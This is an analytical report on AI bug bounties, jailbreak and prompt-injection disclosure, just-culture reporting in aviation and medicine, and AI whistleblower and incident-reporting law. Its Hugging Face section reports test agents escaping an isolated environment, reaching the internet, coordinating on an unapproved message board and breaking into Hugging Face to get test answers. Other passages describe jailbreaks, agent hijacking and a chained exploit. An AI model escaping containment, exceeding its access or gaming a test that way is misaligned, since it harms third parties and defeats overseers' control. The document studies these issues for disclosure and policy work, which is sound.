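Two kinds of attack on AI models come up repeatedly in bounty rules. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. A jailbreak gets a model to break its own rules, such as a rule against giving advice on weapons.

Ordinary bounties are designed for flaws that an engineer can repair and then confirm are fixed. If a web page lacks a permission check, the engineer adds one and the attack stops. A jailbreak may not come from a faulty line of code. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a reworded version of the same request may still get through. Under its bounty rules in 2024, OpenAI credited the first report that led to a change in code or configuration. This test is sensible for a missing permission check but poor for behaviour that comes from a model's training.

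A model can also respond differently each time it gets the same request. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least 50% of the time. Reviewers need many attempts to apply this rule fairly. An attack that works half the time has a 62% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts, but one that works only 40% of the time still has a 37% chance. With 100 attempts, the weaker attack would reach 50 successes only about 3% of the time.

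The 50% rule keeps out unreliable reports, but it also excludes rare failures that matter at scale. An agent that sends a file to the wrong person once in every 200 tasks would do so 5,000 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day. An outsider would struggle to demonstrate the problem, whereas an engineer with access to the logs could count the cases. An internal bounty should therefore not copy this threshold.

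Harm from a model's answers is also a matter of degree. A model might describe a poison in general terms or give working instructions for making it, and reviewers have to decide how much detail counts as a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) dealt with this by setting ten questions and offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) to clear them all. This makes the result clear but the standard very strict. A jailbreak with a 90% chance of success on each question would clear all ten only 35% of the time, given one independent attempt at each.

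Piao and colleagues describe a view that AI flaws need no special treatment because only the outcome matters. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Judging by outcome works well for many prompt injections, because leaked data is easy to recognise. It helps less with jailbreaks, where the only outcome may be text that reviewers disagree about.

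### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues found that 40% of 264 AI vendors ran a bounty and another 16% invited reports without paying for them. They then examined the policies of the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those policies, as of August 2025, listed some common kinds of flaw as eligible or ineligible.

| Kind of flaw | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|
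| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model, often by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accepted flaws that break a familiar security rule or threaten their own property, and were much less willing to accept complaints about what a model says. Their reasons for excluding flaws match the difficulties above. Eight vendors excluded flaws without a demonstrable impact, seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model, five excluded flaws that researchers could not reproduce reliably, and two said they could not patch the problem.

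These exclusions leave a large gap. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Bounties may not suit them, since paying for every false statement a chatbot makes would bring in more reports than any team could review. Piao and colleagues recommended that vendors at least track these problems through separate reporting channels.

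Only 33 bounty programs published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty offered the same rewards as for ordinary flaws, nine offered more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four offered less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

A written policy is an imperfect guide to what a company does. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, fixed a serious prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention AI. Policies can also lag behind known threats. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to say they would accept reports of model extraction, seven years after academics published the first such attack.

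### OpenAI's prices since 2023

In April 2023, OpenAI announced its first bug bounty, which invited outsiders to look for security flaws in its systems (OpenAI, 2023). Rewards ran from $200 to $20,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The company excluded model safety issues, which it said "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they were not separate bugs that it could fix directly.

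| Date | What OpenAI paid for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Security flaws | $20,000 |
| March 2025 | Security flaws | $100,000 |
| August 2025 | Jailbreaks of GPT-5 on biological risks, by invited testers | $25,000 |
| March 2026 | AI safety and abuse flaws | $7,500 |
| November 2026 | Security flaws | $172,000 with bonuses |

Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported that the program turned up 14 flaws in its first 24 hours, with an average payment of $1,287.50 and one award of $6,500. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported 50 accepted flaws, about one for every 90 people who had signed up. By March 2025 OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions, according to Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. That is about nine a month, far below the pace of the first day. Researchers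 may have found the easy flaws first or lost interest, but the totals don't show which.

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced the fivefold increase in the top reward, which applied only to exceptional critical findings. The safety bounty followed a year later. It covers agents that attackers hijack or that take harmful actions, and model answers that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information. It still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for particular harms. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The objection from 2023 has therefore become a condition for a reward, and OpenAI now pays for AI flaws when it can see how to fix them.

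The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the safety bounty pays up to $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security flaws at the time. Researchers who choose their targets by payout, as Google's best bug hunters seem to, have little reason to pursue the safety bounty.

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026, while it was preparing an internal security sprint. The largest basic reward stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can raise it to $172,000. The smaller rewards changed more, with the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupling on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000. If researchers respond as they did at Google, where reports rose by 37% while the average payment nearly tripled,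 the number of reports will grow far less than the rewards.

OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward, and promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. This is a good way to raise rewards, because researchers who expect an increase lose little by reporting now. OpenAI also set aside bonuses for people who test newly launched features, which should bring some reports earlier in a product's life.

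OpenAI's new loyalty scheme has five tiers and pays larger bonuses to researchers who reach the higher ones. Evidence from other bounties is mixed on whether retaining researchers helps. Veterans supplied much of Google's increase in high-value reports, but researchers on HackerOne tended to run out of flaws they could find in any one programme. The scheme is too recent to show which effect is stronger at OpenAI.

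### What was the Hacktron report worth?

*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code in 2026 with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They combined a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum with a flaw in OpenAI's own login system. Together, the flaws gave access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including an OpenAI employee whose account had access to an internal code repository.

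The researchers proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had got in, and avoided viewing sensitive information. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report. It paid them $6,500, the same amount one researcher earned on the first day of the bounty in 2023.

This reward looks cheap for access to an AI developer's internal code. It was 6.5% of OpenAI's maximum reward, and a criminal or a rival government might have paid far more. Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, reported that the team had spent just under $3,000 on AI use. That left a little over $1,170 for each researcher, not counting the value of their time.

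OpenAI can reasonably reply that it paid only for the flaw it was responsible for, because the forum flaw also affected dozens of other services and the login flaw gave the researchers access only after they had broken into the forum. But an attacker benefits from combining the flaws, and a company that prices each one separately may pay much less than the combined attack could cost it. A better rule might base the reward on what the researcher gained access to, and reduce it only if the company could not have blocked that access itself.

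The low bounty did not stop Hacktron from reporting. Hacktron had set out to test leading AI developers and also sells security tools, so publicity such as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) may have been worth more to it than the bounty. The amount may matter more to the next team deciding whether to spend weeks on OpenAI or on a company that pays better. OpenAI raised its bounties in November, about six weeks after the story and too late for Hacktron to qualify for the 30-day top-up. The announcement does not link the increase to the story.

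The case also suggests that AI developers should want staff to report flaws even when they seem too hard to exploit. The researchers found the forum flaw with one version of Claude but could not build a reliable attack until the next version, when they built one overnight. An engineer who decides that a flaw is too hard to exploit may therefore be right for only a few weeks. An engineer who understood the login system might also have noticed the weakness from its design alone. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI did.

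### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Piao and colleagues counted Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among nine vendors that actively supported reports of AI flaws in 2025. They put OpenAI in a less welcoming group because at the time it sent such reports to a separate channel that paid nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies differ most over jailbreaks.

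| Company | AI flaws covered | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Paid; researchers must apply and sign a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from its Fable 5 model | Unpaid; open to anyone, with no secrecy agreement |
| Google | Model extraction and some abuse of AI products, but not jailbreaks | Paid; users can flag harmful answers inside the product |
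| Microsoft | Model extraction, and inputs that make a model behave in highly unexpected ways | Paid, with a separate severity scale for AI flaws |

The entries for Microsoft and for what Google accepts come from policies in force in August 2025, and such policies change often. Microsoft revised its AI rules more than any other vendor in the study, mostly to adjust how it judges flaws and how much it pays for them.

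Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes. The US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. This is plausible, but secrecy is also easier to justify for biological weapons. A software company can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model helped someone find, whereas nobody can withdraw instructions for a biological weapon once they are public.

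Google defends its exclusion of jailbreaks by saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons Google offers instead. They could flag a single answer but not describe a method of attack, and they received no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety team at SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Getting no further reply would discourage most people from sending a second report, though one case does not show how the company treats reports in general.

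### A shared clearing house

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others. A researcher who reports it to one developer under a strict secrecy agreement may be barred from warning the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports all year, vet the people who submit them and grade every jailbreak on the same scale. It would then warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the developers a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. Participating developers would fund the rewards.

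The approach to reporting AI flaws comes from ordinary computer security, where the CERT Coordination Center has passed reports between researchers and software makers since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

How well publication deadlines work depends largely on how quickly developers can fix a jailbreak. A deadline puts useful pressure on a company that can fix the problem in three months, but it could expose the public if the fix takes two years. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's pessimism, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. If they are right, the old system should transfer fairly well, but if Google is right, the clearing house would need longer deadlines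 for the most dangerous cases. Researchers would then again have to wait for the developer.

A clearing house would also collect working attacks on many leading models in one place, which would make it an attractive target for theft. Developers who pay for it could press for lenient grades. However, the proposed organisation would publish how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's fixes took, so outsiders could notice if a developer's results looked too good.

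Developers could adopt some of the proposal without waiting for a new organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, let independent experts hear appeals and allow researchers to discuss their work in general terms after a fix. Developers grade reports themselves, often by criteria that researchers cannot see, and a company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, so both know the system well but would also benefit from better terms for testers.

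### Measuring safety instead of payouts

OpenAI rewarded 209 submissions, so outsiders did find real problems, but the count does not indicate how serious the problems were, how long each repair took or whether attackers had already found them.

An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret. If nobody had won OpenAI's $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, the model might have been very resistant, or skilled testers might have refused to sign the secrecy agreement. A similar OpenAI bounty later drew complaints about its agreement on the forum Hacker News, where one user with relevant interests was reluctant to sign.

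A developer could learn much more by setting some reports aside for testing. Suppose it receives 200 valid jailbreaks that each work 80% of the time. It uses a random 100 of them to improve its safeguards, then tests the new version on all 200. If the success rate falls to 5% on the first hundred but only to 70% on the second, the company has blocked little beyond the attacks it trained on. If the rate on the second hundred falls to 20%, the bounty has probably improved protection against attacks that nobody has reported yet. The company could publish both figures without revealing any of the jailbreaks, although it should block the second hundred right after the test.

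The same test would suit reports from staff, who have a large advantage over outsiders in that they can examine a model before its release. OpenAI's invited testers began work on GPT-5 in September 2025, more than a month after the public started using it. However, paying staff for each jailbreak would be a mistake, because an engineer who knows how a safeguard works could produce dozens of variations on one weakness and claim a reward for each. Giving staff paid time to test, and a reward for finding a new type of weakness, would be harder to exploit.

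Executives may not welcome these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could deter developers from documenting their models' risks, because the records might later help prove negligence. If a manager prefers not to discuss a dangerous model behaviour in writing, an engineer will probably judge whether reports are welcome more by that than by any published reward.

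## Reporting without fear of punishment

Reporting a flaw can mean admitting a mistake or exposing a colleague's, and a reward does little to persuade an engineer who expects to be punished. Surveys in hospitals and on building sites link fear of punishment to less reporting. The evidence is weaker for the popular claim that prizes for low accident counts suppress reports, although there are good reasons to avoid such prizes in security. At AI developers, many of the engineers who would see a flaw first still have little specific legal protection.

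### Mistakes, shortcuts and recklessness

To run a just culture, managers need a way to tell honest mistakes from recklessness. *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a common division into human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. The table applies this division to a stray copy of model weights.

| Behaviour | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
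| Human error | A typing mistake sends the copy to the wrong server | Change the tool so that the mistake is harder to make |
| At-risk behaviour | An engineer uses an ordinary server to save time, as the whole team does | Coach the team and make the approved server quicker to use |
| Reckless behaviour | An engineer turns off monitoring to hide a copy that a manager had forbidden | Discipline the engineer |

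Shortcuts are the hardest to judge, because the team will hide them if managers punish them, but they will spread if managers ignore them. It helps to judge what people did rather than how it turned out. If two engineers take the same shortcut and an attacker finds only one, punishing only the engineer whose shortcut was found teaches everyone else to keep quiet and hope theirs isn't.

### How aviation protects prompt reporters

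The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States has worked on this principle since 1975. It followed a 1974 crash in which an airliner hit a mountain. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation revealed that people in aviation were not sharing information. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks before the crash, but only that airline's pilots had heard about it.

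The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so people are reluctant to confess to it. NASA, which has no such power, receives the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. A strip on the form identifies the sender.
2. NASA checks for crimes and accidents, and passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
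3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes its findings.

The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports, and apart from those about crimes and accidents it does not use them to punish anyone. It may still hear about a violation from another source, such as a controller. It can then record that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if:

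- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that they reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace on 1 June and reports it on 8 June can therefore keep flying even if a controller complains. The same pilot would lose that protection by noticing the mistake at once but waiting until 20 June to report it.

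This waiver is effectively a reward for early reporting, and AOPA says pilots often file reports to obtain it. Unlike a bounty, it doesn't give anyone a reason to break a rule just to report it. An AI developer could similarly promise not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake within two days of noticing it.

NASA (2021) has discussed applying its reporting model to other fields, but an AI developer would have to change at least two parts of it. One is anonymity. Thousands of pilots might have made a given error, whereas a server's logs may show that only one engineer could have made a particular copy of the weights. The security team also needs to know exactly where the copy is, and that alone may identify the engineer. The developer could more realistically promise that the security team, which will know who reported the mistake, will not tell the engineer's manager.

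The other is the exclusion of accidents. Unlike a plane crash, the theft of model weights can easily go unnoticed. If protection ended once harm had occurred, an engineer who suspected that an attacker had already found the copy would have a strong reason to stay silent when the company most needed to know. A developer should therefore protect employees who report honest mistakes, even after a breach.

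It is hard to tell how much safer the system has made flying, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

### Better-led hospital units recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found in 1996 that a high error count can be a good sign. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her study of eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Better-led units had more errors, not fewer as Edmondson had expected. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

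Her explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 16, while another makes 30 and reports 6. The first unit is safer but looks more dangerous because it reports almost three times as many errors.

The best evidence for this explanation is that the correlation with coaching depended on how the investigators learned of each error. It was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for those that the chart reviews also found. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

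Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate how many errors people made from how many they reported. The study therefore does not prove that the open units were safer, but it gives executives a strong reason not to rank teams by how few flaws they report.

An AI developer could easily repeat her comparison by using automated scans instead of chart reviews. If the scans find similar numbers of flaws in two teams' systems but one team voluntarily reports five times as many, that team is probably more open, not more careless.

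### What raises reporting in medicine

Hospitals have tried many ways to get staff to report more, but few researchers have tested them well. Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, a systematic review, found only four studies good enough to include. Reporting rose significantly in two of them, though in one only after nine months. The reviewers considered the evidence too weak to support any advice to hospitals.

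A broader review from 2015, *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, describes a more encouraging result at two Australian hospitals, which combined staff education, several ways to report, changes in how they managed reports and better feedback. Reporting rose significantly among both nurses and doctors, but because the changes were combined, it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

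Most of the evidence on punishment comes from asking staff what worries them. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 papers and found that nurses feared the consequences of reporting and their organisations' habit of blaming people. *Incident Reporting Behaviours and Associated Factors among Nurses* (Engeda, 2016) found that only about a quarter of nurses at an Ethiopian hospital reported incidents. The table compares the odds of reporting for nurses with and without each fear.

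| Fear | Odds of reporting |
|---|---|
| Legal penalty | 91% lower |
| Loss of prestige among colleagues | 75% lower |
| Punishment by the hospital | 73% lower |

A waiver like the FAA's would address only the fear of official penalties. Among the nurses Engeda surveyed, colleagues' opinions mattered about as much as punishment by the hospital, and no rule can stop people from thinking less of someone. However, Engeda surveyed the nurses only once, and some who never reported may have cited fear because it was an acceptable excuse.

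Badran and colleagues tested a remedy at a hospital in Cairo by teaching 70 head nurses about just culture. Afterwards, the 400 staff nurses said they were less silent and more likely to report errors. The improvements were very large, but the study had no comparison group and relied on questionnaires. Nurses who knew what the programme was for may have given the answers the researchers wanted.

Feeling safe may also not be enough to get people to report problems. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery et al., 2025) cites a study of cancer radiotherapy staff in which physicians felt safer speaking up than other professions did, but were less likely to use the reporting system. Physicians may have had other ways to raise problems, or felt that filling in forms was someone else's job. A senior researcher at an AI developer might likewise mention a flaw to a friend and never file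 a report.

### Prizes for low accident counts

Some employers reward workers for having few accidents. A factory might pay everyone a $100 bonus after a year with no reported injuries, which rewards workers for avoiding injuries but also for hiding them.

This is a serious worry, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little research to confirm it. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) identified only two studies that tested whether safety rewards affected injury reporting. One surveyed nurses about prizes for low injury rates, the other examined rewards for safe behaviour, and neither found an effect. Both relied on workers' impressions of how much people reported.

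The case against prizes therefore rested mainly on the judgement of experts and industry officials. Several told GAO that workers may hide minor injuries to protect a large reward, and that team prizes make this worse by adding pressure from colleagues. They also said proof is scarce because researchers usually cannot see the medical records that would reveal unreported injuries.

GAO opened its report with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. This shows that a workplace can have low injury rates and still be seriously dangerous, but not that the bonuses caused workers to stay silent.

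*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices. The table shows the share who said people on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time.

| Policy on the site | Sites with the policy | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline, or threats of it, for being injured | 24% | 48% |
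| Prizes for individuals without injuries | 56% | 45% |
| Prizes for crews with few injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards for supervisors with few injuries | 47% | 47% |

Reporting was about half as common where employers punished injured workers, but slightly more common where they offered prizes. Sites with prizes may have been better run in other ways, since they were also more likely to coach workers about safety. Apprentices also could not count injuries that colleagues hid from them. Still, if prizes had strongly suppressed reporting on these sites, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

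Some workers hide injuries to win a prize. One apprentice described the attitude as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* describes a survey of 135 plumbers and pipefitters in which 27% admitted they had failed to report an injury at least once. Fear of losing a safety prize was one reason, but 72% of that group thought the injury was too small to report.

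AI developers should be more cautious about such prizes than this mixed evidence suggests, because a security flaw is much easier to hide than a workplace injury. Suppose ten engineers each receive $1,000 if their team goes a year without a security incident. An engineer who reports that someone has copied the weights loses $1,000 and costs colleagues another $9,000. Even if the company pays an internal bounty of $500 for the report, the engineer still loses $500. It is safer to reward people for reporting and never to reward a lack of reports.

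OSHA (2018), the US workplace safety regulator, makes a similar distinction for injuries. Employers may always reward workers for reporting hazards and near misses, but they may offer prizes for low injury counts only if they take adequate steps to keep workers free to report injuries. OSHA warned that telling staff they will face no retaliation may not be enough when reporting would lose them a substantial reward. Its suggested remedies include measuring whether workers are willing to report. The planted flaws and staged attacks described earlier would measure this for security problems.

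### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

The best-known dispute over a security warning at an AI developer concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. He gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or research secrets. He first shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, then sent it to board members after a serious security incident a few weeks later. He said this angered the leadership and that he received a formal warning.

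OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner months later, officially for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than just warned.

OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure. She also rejected his description of OpenAI's security, and said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. The two sides may have been referring to different incidents.

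Nobody outside OpenAI can establish the reason for the dismissal without the records. The accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because a company can have a real complaint about a leak and still treat it more harshly after an unwelcome memo. The uncertainty alone may deter other staff from reporting. An engineer considering a report to the board cannot see OpenAI's files either, and knows only that a colleague sent such a report and later lost his job.

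OpenAI could have reduced the damage by having someone independent of the managers he had criticised decide whether the leak justified dismissal. Any company can make this a rule for staff who have recently reported a security problem.

### Exit agreements and internal channels

A month after the dismissal, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth far more than any bounty. Chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

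In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that restricted criticism and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included such restrictions, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

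The main companies now have formal channels for reporting concerns. OpenAI set up a hotline for anonymous reports and published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer in charge of it, and reports about that officer can go to the board. Google has a company-wide ethics helpline and a code of conduct that forbids retaliation. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, of the companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy.

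Outsiders generally can't tell whether staff trust these channels. If a hotline gets no calls, it could mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to call. Companies could publish how many reports they receive and how many of the people who made them still work there a year later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's July 2026 incident raised the same questions about a whole company: who knew, when they told others, and whether they had to. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe what was public at the time. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one unreleased, with some safeguards turned off. Agents built on the models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data,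 to get answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that OpenAI's summary left important questions open, including how and when the company detected the break-in, how quickly it warned those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

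METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. An employee who noticed the board early could have given OpenAI valuable warning, but a company's own summary can leave out whether anyone did.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose any of this. Laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way, but only California's was in force in July. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers only incidents that meet all three of its conditions.

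| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possibly, but it is unclear whether the agents tried to hide what they did |
| This happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour | Arguably, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception |
| The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Doubtful, because the damage was limited |

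Arnold and Llerena therefore thought the answer was arguably no. They objected that a developer may need an investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive, although the point of a report is to start one. Under the same definitions in SB 53, a developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a spy could copy a company's best model without triggering a report. Arnold and Llerena want model theft to be reportable even when nobody has yet been harmed.

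Stricter rules could also make companies more secretive. In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, the business professor Timothy Laseter warned that companies might hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. This is the argument for a just culture applied to companies, but it is weaker for them than for nurses, because a company can profit from concealment and has lawyers to manage the risk. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker suggested product recalls as a model, in which companies have reasons to come forward voluntarily and face real consequences if they don't.

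Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo independent audits.

### Legal protection for staff

Incident-reporting laws tell companies what to disclose. Whistleblower laws protect individuals who raise a problem, and for AI they vary widely.

| Rule | Status | Reports it protects |
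|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the act, by staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None specifically; the state's general whistleblower law applies |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Protection for AI Act reports since August 2026 | Workers' reports of breaches of the AI Act |
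| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, not law | Reports of any security lapse that could let someone acquire leading AI technology, and of AI-related dangers or violations of federal law |

SB 53 bans retaliation, as well as contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors every quarter. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, this would shift much of the burden of proof to the employer.

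The protection is narrow, however. An engineer who maintains servers may not count as responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A stray copy of model weights may not pose a specific enough danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The engineer has a better case if the copy violates the security commitments that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but careless security is often legal.

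In the EU, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go directly to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days.

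The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* fits early vulnerability reporting best. It would cover reports of any lapse that could allow the theft of state-of-the-art AI, even if no law was broken and no catastrophe was likely. It would protect employees, contractors and former staff, whether they report to a supervisor or to the government. It would not cover sending a document to outside researchers, as Aschenbrenner did.

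Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, someone who proved retaliation could get their job back, receive double their lost pay and have their legal costs covered. An engineer on $300,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $900,000 in back pay, plus interest. Employers could not remove these rights by contract, including through restrictive exit agreements. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had backed the bill, but LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, recorded no progress between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026.

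An AI developer could put the bill's definition of a security vulnerability into its own contracts without waiting for Congress. It could include the same protection for contractors and let an outside arbitrator decide whether it had kept its promise.

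## From report to repair

Even when engineers feel safe speaking up and expect a reward, the flaws they report may go unfixed. Reporting a flaw makes a system safer only if engineers repair the flaw before an attacker uses it. In 2026, AI models made flaws so easy to find that some organisations received more reports than they could check. This gives AI developers less reason to pay staff for finding flaws and more reason to reward those who assess, repair and prevent them.

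### Where reports get stuck

After a report arrives, someone has to confirm it, find the team responsible, write a fix and install it on every affected machine. The table follows the bottlenecks listed in OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide to organising security work around AI agents.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Reviewers confirm the flaw, merge duplicates and rank its urgency | Duplicates hide the urgent reports |
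| Assignment | Reviewers find the team that runs the affected system | The report waits for an owner |
| Repair | Engineers write and test a fix | They repeat work the reviewers have already done |
| Release | Engineers install the fix everywhere and test it again | They treat the flaw as fixed once colleagues approve the new code |

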